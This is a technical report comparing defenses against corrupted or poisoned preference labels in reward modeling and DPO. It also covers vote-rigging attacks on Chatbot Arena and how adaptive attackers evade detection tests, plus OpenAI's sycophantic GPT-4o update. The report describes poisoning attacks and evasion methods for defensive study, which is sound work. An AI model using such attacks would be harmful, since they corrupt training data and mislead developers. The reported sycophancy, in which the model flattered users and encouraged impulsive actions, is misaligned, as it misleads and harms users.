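$$\delta_i = \max\big(\log(1/\lambda - 1) - z_i,\ 0\big)$$

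2. With the corrections fixed, the reward model takes an ordinary training step.

The first step adds almost no computation because it has an exact formula. It caps each label's influence on training at λ. If λ is 0.5, a label that agrees with the model gets no correction. A label that the model contradicts by 3 points gets a correction of 3, which reduces its influence from 0.95 in ordinary training to 0.5. R³M keeps such a label, whereas high-loss filtering would discard it.

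Bukharin and colleagues prove that the estimated rewards can be as accurate as with clean data, to within a constant factor, as long as there are no more corrupted labels than distinct prompt-response combinations. But the proof sets the penalty at a level that corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above, where every correction is zero. The guarantee therefore also applies to an ordinary reward model, so any evidence that R³M does better has to come from the experiments.

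In the experiments with simulated robots, the labels came from the simulator's true reward and were corrupted in three ways. The first made the simulated annotators less certain on close calls, the second made them judge mostly by the end of each clip, and the third reversed the labels on the clearest pairs in each batch. R³M beat ordinary reward modeling in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, corruption and severity. When close calls were noisy, it raised one robot's return from 67% to 85% of what training on the true reward achieved, and another's from 41% to 65%.

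R³M helped much less when the clearest pairs were reversed, which is the case closest to deliberate sabotage. At the highest severity, with about a quarter of each batch reversed, ordinary training reached 9%, 21% and 8% of the achievable return on the three robots, and R³M reached 21%, 26% and 16%.

Bukharin and colleagues also combined the method with DPO on Llama 2 7B, using human labels with no added flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared responses to 800 prompts per task with those from the model before preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9% with DPO alone to 64.1% with the combined method on Anthropic's dialogues, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Training twice, with a filter in between, did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but took twice as much compute.

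R³M gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude's judgments matched these labels less often than the rest. The paper takes this as evidence that the datasets contain noisy preferences. The result is consistent with noise, but a language model whose judgments follow majority taste would also disagree with labels from people who sincerely hold minority preferences.

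### Some pairs attract more errors than others

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of an error should depend on what the annotator is looking at. In their method, FA-DPO, an annotator forms an honest preference under the Bradley-Terry model, and then something reverses the label with a probability εₓ that varies from pair to pair. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the loss is

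$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big)$$

Nobody observes εₓ, so a logistic regression estimates it from six properties of the pair:

- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths
- the average log-probability that the language model gives them, and the difference
- their average implicit reward, and the difference

The regression uses these features because long or convoluted text is harder to judge and a small gap in reward suggests a close call. The regression and the language model take turns learning, after an initial period in which only the regression learns. In a test with 20% of labels reversed and equal turns of 20 batches, accuracy was 98.6% with this initial period and 85.0% without it.

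The estimate of εₓ determines how strongly a label affects training and in which direction. At εₓ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. At 0.5, the label has no effect. Above 0.5, the effect reverses, so training treats the label as if the annotator had chosen the other response.

For the main tests, Xu and colleagues built a logistic model that gave each pair a flip probability based on properties of this kind. They adjusted the model to produce the share of flips they wanted and reversed every pair it scored above 0.8. They then measured how often each trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. The "best alternative" is the best of rDPO, cDPO and two other methods.

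| Model and data | Labels reversed | DPO | Best alternative | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, rDPO was less accurate than DPO on Pythia-1B, at 47.7%, because the flips were not uniform. FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy. The methods differed less in the quality of their generated text. In the same setting, an AI judge preferred FA-DPO's responses to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative.

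These results show that FA-DPO can learn and undo label flips that follow a simple rule, as the simulated flips did. In the tests with added flips, the researchers limited the estimator to the two length properties so that it would not match the true mechanism exactly, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual flip probabilities. Before adding the flips, they also removed UltraFeedback pairs with small quality differences, which excluded many close calls on which honest people would have disagreed.

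The estimator would have little evidence of an attack that targets a subject, because none of the six properties records what a pair is about. The loss alone also can't distinguish flipped labels from honest disagreement. A 40–60 vote fits perfectly if all honest annotators prefer the first response and 60% of the labels are flipped, and it fits just as well if 40% honestly prefer it and no labels are flipped. The method can choose between these explanations only by using evidence from other pairs with similar lengths and scores.

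### At most K labels are false, in any pattern

The methods so far assume a pattern of corruption. Yang and colleagues assume only a limit on the number of flips, K, and ask how much damage any choice of K labels could do. Their analysis covers log-linear policies, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. Let ψ(x, y) be the list of features of response y to prompt x, scaled to a length of at most 1. For such a policy, reversing a label changes its gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The size of that change is the pair's impact score:

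$$s_i = \beta\,\big\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \big\rVert$$

A pair of nearly identical responses has a score near zero, and a pair of very different ones can score up to 2β. The score doesn't depend on which response is labeled the winner, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the label.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It does not try to find the false labels. It removes the places where a false label could do most, at the cost of whatever honest labels were there. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives the one at rank r a weight of

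$$w = e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}, \qquad r \le K$$

where a larger τ means milder treatment. In the main experiment K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair kept 9% of its weight and pairs near the cutoff kept almost all of theirs.

The resulting gradient differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data for two reasons, and Yang and colleagues bound the effect of each separately. Let N be the number of pairs and δ(K) the highest score left after trimming.

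| Source of error | Upper bound for Trim-K |
|---|---|
| Bias from the defense, which would exist even if every label were honest | [K δ(K) + the sum of the K removed scores] / N, which is at most 4βK/N |
| Effect of false labels that survive the trimming | K δ(K) / (N − K) |

The 4βK/N bound follows because no score exceeds 2β, so each of the two terms in the brackets is at most 2βK. If training stays within a bounded region, the bounds on the gradient also limit how far the final model can be from the clean one, however long training lasts.

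The guarantee holds for every attack of at most K flips, including one designed by somebody who knows the defense, but it does not by itself show that trimming helps. In the dataset of 10,000 labels with 60 flips and β = 1, the bias could be as large as 0.024 and the surviving effect about 0.012. Without trimming, the 60 flips could shift the average gradient by at most 0.012. The sum of the two bounds in the table is never smaller than the corresponding bound for doing nothing. The actual bias may be far below its bound, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rank methods.

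Limiting the average gradient also does little to protect a subject with few labels. The 100 vaccination labels are 1% of the data, so a small shift in the average can be enough to reverse what the model learns from them.

### The training data are only roughly right

In distributionally robust optimization, the developer assumes that the recorded preferences are close to the true ones, without specifying where they differ. The developer then defines a set of distributions near the recorded data and trains the model to do well on the worst of them. The results depend heavily on how the developer defines "near".

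Jian and Yang's version allows a fraction ρ of the probability on each label to move to the opposite choice. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, show that the worst case then has a simple form:

$$\ell(z) + \rho\,\max(z, 0)$$

The added term penalises the model for being confident in a label. For a single label, the best score difference is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), as in cDPO, and it falls to zero once ρ reaches one half. The full method also accounts for changes in the mix of user groups and in the wording of prompts.

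*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr.DPO, which in practice weights each label in proportion to exp(−ℓ/β′), where ℓ is the label's loss and β′ is a constant. Labels to which the model gives low probability therefore count for less. When β′ is 1, the weight is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. KLDPO, another distributionally robust method, instead gives extra weight to labels with above-average loss. Its companion, WDPO, adds a penalty for the model's sensitivity to small changes in the responses' features.

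Jian and Yang tested TPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO on Llama 3.2 1B, reversing some of the training labels and keeping the test labels clean. A reward model had generated the preferences, so the data contained no honest disagreement. All methods got worse as the share of reversed labels rose. When the reversals were random, rDPO did best, and TPO was generally better than DPO and about as good as Dr.DPO. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the largest differences in reward, Dr.DPO did well at low rates of reversal, and TPO did better than all the others at higher rates.

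### Which defenses held up under attack

Yang and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same 160,000 Reddit comparisons, with labels flipped either at random or by one of two attacks. The high-impact attack reversed the pairs with the highest impact scores, and the targeted attack picked flips that together steered the model toward a policy the attacker chose. In each case 30% of the labels were false, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. "Anchored" versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The numbers are distances from the model trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

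| Method | No flips | Random flips | High-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, anchored | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
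| Trim-K, anchored | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO, the best method against random flips, was the worst against the targeted attack. With ε = 0.3, it increased the influence of every label, including the false ones, and ended up nearly four times as far from the clean model as DPO with no defense. Dr.DPO did almost as badly because, once the model had begun to fit the attacker's labels, it predicted the honest ones poorly, and Dr.DPO gave them less weight.

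Trim-K did best against the high-impact attack, which reversed exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the false labels were among those pairs, and trimming made the result slightly worse than no defense. Anchoring helped far more. It cut the distance from 0.289 to 0.130 by itself, and adding trimming lowered it only to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO did slightly better than both, but their distance stayed at roughly 0.1 under every attack and even with no attack. They seem to be stable because they learn less from any labels.

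The zeros in the first column for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K depend on the developer knowing that there is no attack and setting K to zero. When the labels were clean but K stayed at 48,000, the distances were 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In practice a developer has to guess K. The guarantee no longer applies if the guess is too low, and the method needlessly discards or weakens honest labels if it is too high.

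Smaller attacks reverse some of these conclusions. On 6,000-pair samples from three datasets, the anchored methods stayed closer to the clean model than DPO did when the attacker controlled 20% or 30% of the labels. At 5% they were all farther away, so the defense did more damage than the attack. On the Reddit sample, for example, DPO's distance was 0.015 and the anchored methods' was 0.030 (these figures use a simpler measure and can't be compared with the table). A developer can't solve this by defending only against large attacks, because the most successful narrow attack on a reward model needed only 0.3% of the labels.

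These experiments also used log-linear policies on top of a small, frozen text encoder, not language models. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so the proofs don't apply. When Yang and colleagues tested a network with eight hidden units at 30% flips, anchored trimming again beat anchoring alone (0.115 against 0.141), and recomputing the impact scores every 500 steps lowered the figure to 0.106. This is encouraging, but the network is far smaller than a model with billions of parameters.

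### What happens to a sincere minority

Several of these methods reduce the influence of a minority, including honest dissenters, as surely as a filter would, even though they don't identify anyone as malicious. We can see this by calculating what a model learns under each loss from a single pair with many labels, if it is free to give the pair any score difference.

In the first case below, everyone is honest and the vote splits 73–27, so the accurate difference is 1. The second case is the vaccination attack, which reverses 60 of 100 honest votes. The settings are illustrative except for β′ = 1, which Yang and colleagues used for Dr.DPO.

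| Method and setting | Honest 73–27 split: lead of the majority's choice | After the attack: lead of the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| rDPO with ε = 0.2, or FA-DPO if it estimates 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| R³M with λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Dr.DPO with β′ = 1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| TPO's label penalty with ρ = 0.2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Trim-K | 1.0, or nothing if it removes the pair | 0.41, or nothing if it removes the pair |

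The noise corrections treat some minority labels as errors, which exaggerates the majority's lead. Papers often quote noise rates above 20%, so a flip rate of 0.2 is not extreme. If that noise comes from honest disagreement, rDPO with this flip rate will turn an 80–20 split into a unanimous one. R³M caps the influence of the 27 dissenting labels but not of the 73 labels that agree with the model. With β′ = 1, Dr.DPO turns any majority, however small, into a certain preference.

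After the attack, the same mechanisms help the attacker. Most labels on this subject are now his, so R³M applies its corrections to the 40 honest labels.

FA-DPO is a little different because it estimates εₓ for each pair rather than each annotator, so it doesn't single out dissenters. But if annotators disagree especially often about long answers, it may estimate that labels on long answers are unreliable. If εₓ for a pair exceeds 0.5, it would train on the reverse of every label for that pair.

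TPO's penalty errs in the other direction by understating the majority's lead, which gives the minority more influence than its votes warrant. This weakens the attack by reducing the attacker's lead to a tie, but it would also reduce a sincere 60–40 majority to a tie. Ties on every contested question could make a model's behavior on those questions fairly arbitrary.

Trim-K does not use information about which annotator chose which response, so it never favors a majority over a minority on the same pair. But it may remove whole subjects from the training data. A detailed answer and a refusal differ greatly, so pairs that contain one of each probably have high impact scores, and honest annotators often disagree about refusals. Before relying on Trim-K, a developer should check what the removed pairs are about.

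### Making a false label less profitable

All of these methods take the labels as given. A developer can also change how training combines the labels so that annotators have less to gain from lying. As the earlier example with three responses showed, an annotator can help a favorite under ordinary reward modeling by voting insincerely between the two other responses. A rule for combining labels is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting.

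The median is the standard example of a method that limits harm without identifying a culprit. Suppose five annotators want a model's level of caution, on a scale from 0 to 10, to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A developer who averages these numbers gets 4, and the last annotator can raise that to 4.8 by claiming to want 10. The median is also 4, but the same exaggeration doesn't change it. The last annotator could move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which would lower it, further from the 6 they want.

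*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Kleine Buening and colleagues, applies this idea to preference labels. They show that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can cause an arbitrarily large loss of overall welfare. Their algorithm estimates a reward function for each annotator, combines the estimates with a median, and favors policies that score well even under pessimistic assumptions. It is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and labels grow, provided the labels cover the relevant responses well enough.

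Making a method strategyproof worsens its fit to what honest people want. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of annotators. This happens because a rule that ignores exaggeration must also ignore some sincere strong feelings. If five honest annotators want 2, 2, 2, 9 and 10, the median is 2 and the average is 5. The sum of squared distances between the result and the five values is 113 for the median and 68 for the average.

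The median also protects only against exaggeration, and an attacker who controls several accounts doesn't need to exaggerate. Adding four attackers to 66 honest annotators moves the median by two places in the ranking. This makes little difference if the honest answers are close together. But if 33 honest annotators want 2 and 33 want 8, the median starts at 5, and four attackers who ask for 10 move it to 8, while the average moves only from 5 to 5.3.

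## Monitoring voters and users in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, many people who supply preferences have not been hired or screened. For example, some of NVIDIA's training data came from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to the site writes a prompt, reads answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

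The votes also feed a widely cited leaderboard. Someone may vote dishonestly only to lift a model's ranking, but a reward model trained on that vote would still learn from a false label.

### Comparing one visitor with past voters

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a test for anomalous users, which identifies each user by IP address. For every new vote, it looks up all past votes on the same two models. A past vote H is 0 if the voter preferred the first model and 1 if the voter preferred the second. If the new vote is H′, its p-value is

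$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of past votes with } H \ge H'}{1 + \text{number of past votes}}$$

Suppose 199 people have compared two models and 39 of them preferred the second. A new vote for the second model gets a p-value of 40/200, or 0.20. A vote for the first gets a p-value of 1, because every past vote is at least 0. With the formula as printed, a vote for the first model never counts against the voter, even when most people prefer the second.

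One unpopular vote means little, so the test combines a user's votes by a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in the 1920s. After j votes, the user's score is

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log p_i$$

If the p-values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this score would follow a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The test checks the score at five random points during a user's first 100 votes and flags the user if an honest voter would have at most an α/5 chance of scoring that high. An honest voter's chance of being flagged in any of the five checks is then at most α. Chiang and colleagues chose random points so that users can't time their behavior around the checks.

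The cutoff is hard to reach. If a visitor votes 50 times, always on pairs where 20% of past voters preferred the second model, each vote for the second model adds 3.22 to the score and each vote for the first adds nothing. With α = 0.1, the cutoff after 50 votes is about 131, so the visitor would have to choose the second model at least 41 times to be flagged. An honest visitor would choose it about ten times and score about 32, and someone who flipped a coin would score about 80. Real scores would differ somewhat because the site also records ties.

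Most visitors vote too few times for the test to work. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. There is only a 14% chance that any of the five checks falls within a user's first three votes. Even then, three votes would trigger a flag only if, on average, no more than about 8% of past voters had made similar choices. The test would therefore almost never catch an attacker who spread false votes over many addresses.

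### How many users it caught

To evaluate the test, Chiang and colleagues picked out 25 anomalous users by hand. These were people or programs whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. The comparison group was 25 users with at least 50 votes each and no sign of abnormal behavior in their prompts. The published version of *Chatbot Arena* gives the results for two settings:

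| Setting | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of flagged users who were anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 93% |
| α = 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 72% |

The paper reports a true-positive rate of 90%. This fits the 93% in the last column, which is the share of flagged users who were anomalous, but only 52% of anomalous users were caught at the same setting. The 93% also depends on half of the sample being anomalous. If 1% of users were anomalous, the same detection rates would make only about 12% of flagged users anomalous. The same base-rate problem limits annotator audits.

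The samples are small, and none of the 25 anomalous users was known to have a goal. They were also the easiest kind to recognize, since a person could identify them by reading their prompts. Chiang and colleagues found that the users the test missed behaved abnormally only some of the time, as a careful attacker would.

### Honest visitors who fail

The test's guarantee assumes that an honest visitor's vote on two models is like a random draw from past votes on the same two models. But visitors choose their own prompts, and which model is better can depend on the prompt. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on movie recommendations.

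Suppose that 80% of past votes on this pair went to GPT-4, and that a film enthusiast who asks only about movies prefers Llama in 47% of 50 comparisons. That is about 23 votes for Llama, compared with the ten expected from past votes. A voter whose preferences matched the past votes would choose Llama that often about once in 30,000 cases. The film enthusiast would pass the cautious test above, with a score of about 74, but so would the coin-flipper, who chooses Llama about 25 times. A test sensitive enough to flag the coin-flipper would almost certainly flag the film enthusiast too.

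More unusual visitors could fail even the cautious test. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analyzed, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language made up less than 2%. If the usually stronger model handles a visitor's language badly, that visitor might honestly prefer the other model in 45 of 50 comparisons. The visitor's score would then be 145, well above the cutoff.

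There are too few votes to fix this by comparing visitors only with people who asked about similar things. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so 240,000 votes average about 200 per pair. The largest of the 600 topics that Chiang and colleagues found accounts for only 1% of prompts, so each pair has about two past votes on that topic.

The history is also an imperfect standard for other reasons. Experts who looked up the facts agreed with visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% or 90% of the time, depending on the models. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, so a visitor who checks facts carefully will depart from the history. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people have come to expect more from language models. If so, today's honest voters would vote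 differently from those of two years ago.

### What the vote-manipulation studies concluded

Two studies simulated deliberate manipulation of the leaderboard using past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), written with the site's developers, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) both found that a few hundred to a few thousand false votes could move a chosen model several places.

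Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed a different test for suspicious voters. It calculates how probable a user's whole series of choices would be for an ordinary voter:

$$T = -2\ln \prod_{i} P(\text{choice } i \mid \text{ordinary voter})$$

The site then simulates many ordinary voters and flags any user whose series of votes is less probable than 99% of the simulated ones. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model wasn't involved. It failed against attackers whose other votes followed the public ranking, because those votes looked ordinary.

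For that case, the researchers suggest publishing slightly altered ratings. An attacker who copies the altered ranking will make choices that fit it better than the true one, and the site can test for this. Larger alterations make attackers easier to catch but make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. The method depends on attackers using the site's published ratings, and someone posing as a sincere dissenter on vaccines would know how to vote without them.

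Min, Pang and colleagues tested several defenses. Suspending users who gave the same answer many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid this by varying the answers. The test from Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked against two attacks that were more varied, until the attacker adapted. In one case, adapting cut detection accuracy to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain in ranking by less than 15%.

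They also tried removing suspicious votes instead of suspicious users. Their filter discards a vote for the weaker model whenever the stronger model's chance of winning, based on the ratings, exceeds a threshold. Even at the strictest threshold they report, 70%, the two most efficient attacks raised the target by six or seven places. Like the removal of high-loss labels, the filter would discard honest dissent. If honest voters split 75–25 between two models, a 70% threshold would remove every minority vote.

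Neither study found a complete defense. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many people to cast ordinary-looking votes. They therefore judge safeguards by how much each one raises the cost of an attack. An attacker who needs N actions on a site that allows m per account must obtain N/m accounts, so halving the limit doubles that number. A login requirement makes each account more expensive, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for programs) makes each action more expensive.

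These measures also affect honest users. The researchers suggest the median user's activity as one simple option for the limit, but that would restrict about half of the honest users. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they have to log in, which would change the mix of preferences it collects even if every vote remained sincere.

### What the site changed

Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and collaborated with its developers. Before the collaboration, the site already had Cloudflare bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes from conversations that revealed a model's name. When the paper appeared in January 2025, the developers were adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA puzzle.

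Under its leaderboard policy, updated in April 2026, Arena, as the site now calls itself, publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data so that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use these to check how votes become rankings, but not necessarily whether the voters were sincere.

Dishonest voters threaten the rankings, but so do people who vote arbitrarily, without regard to quality, and safeguards against bots don't stop them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used 55,000 published votes to examine how different shares of arbitrary votes would change three models' positions.

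### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

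User ratings played a part in the sycophancy of an update to GPT‑4o. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings apply to single responses, so they are not strictly preference labels, but they also train the model toward what people like. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

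This can happen even when every rating truthfully reports how a user felt about an answer. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If both signals have a weight of 1, the frank answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If the developer doubles the weight of the ratings, the flattering answer wins by 2.2 to 2.0, even though the ratings have not changed.

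A detector of malicious labels would have had nothing to find here, since the problem did not require anyone to try to change the model. If most users enjoy being agreed with, an outlier detector might even flag the minority who marked down flattering answers, and filtering out their ratings would make the problem worse.

User ratings plausibly contributed to the change, and OpenAI's account supports this, but how much they contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and named other possible contributors, including newer data and changes in how the model used memory. It did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the ratings.

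### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behavior | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

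The company released the model because of positive signals from users in a trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak safeguard against flattery because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded. People who like flattery when they rate an answer will probably like it in a trial too.

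The experts' impressions came from a different source, which made them more valuable than their small number suggested, but they were vague, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when the numbers look good. A sycophancy test would catch a repeat of this failure but might not catch the next trait that users reward and later regret.

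### AI-written answers on survey platforms

Paid annotators may also stop giving their own opinions. Researchers have examined this problem in online surveys, and it matters for preference data because developers and academics recruit annotators from some of the same platforms. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied participants who use language models to write their answers and linked the practice to answers becoming more alike.

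A program can also take the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent whose answers were coherent and plausible enough to pass for a person's. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. His experiment does not show how many survey respondents are programs.

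Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026, and they then released it themselves. One of them works for the recruitment platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. These disclosed interests are a reason to read the reply carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Developers need to distinguish what an attacker can do from how often it happens, because a threat that affects one annotator in a thousand calls for a different response from one that affects one in five.

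For preference labels, the main concern is that annotators who use AI may all err in the same direction. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair of responses, and 20% of annotators pass the task to the same language model, which always picks the longer one. The longer response then gets 60% of the labels (the 20%, plus half of the remaining 80%). If those annotators had instead been careless and chosen at random, the split would have stayed at 50–50.

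Annotators who use the same model to choose their labels may only want to save time, but their labels could look like those of a coordinated group. They might also pass checks meant to catch careless workers, since a capable model can answer clear test items correctly and may repeat its choices more reliably than a person. A developer who found a cluster of such labels would have good reason to remove it, but little basis for concluding that anyone had attacked the data.

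### Why the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

None of the studies described so far documents a confirmed case of malicious labels in a developer's preference data. In the poisoning experiments, the researchers created the false labels themselves. In the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

Model developers have a motive to manipulate votes. Min, Pang and colleagues point out that a high leaderboard position is valuable publicity. In 2026, organized groups also said they aim to corrupt the text that companies use to train AI, though they target web pages rather than preference labels.

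The lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because attacks could go unreported. A developer might not notice an attack, or might find no evidence of intent outside the labels. Even with that evidence, it might not publish the finding, because doing so could embarrass the company and show other attackers what worked.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has attacked a dataset. If the dataset's owner would detect 30% of attacks and disclose 30% of those, only 9% would become public. Hearing of no attack should then lower the developer's estimate to about 4.6%. If 90% of attacks became public, it would lower the estimate to about 0.5%.

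Nobody outside these companies knows the detection rate, but a developer can estimate its own by secretly adding false labels to a copy of the data and counting how many the monitoring staff find. If they find almost none, the absence of past alarms is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.
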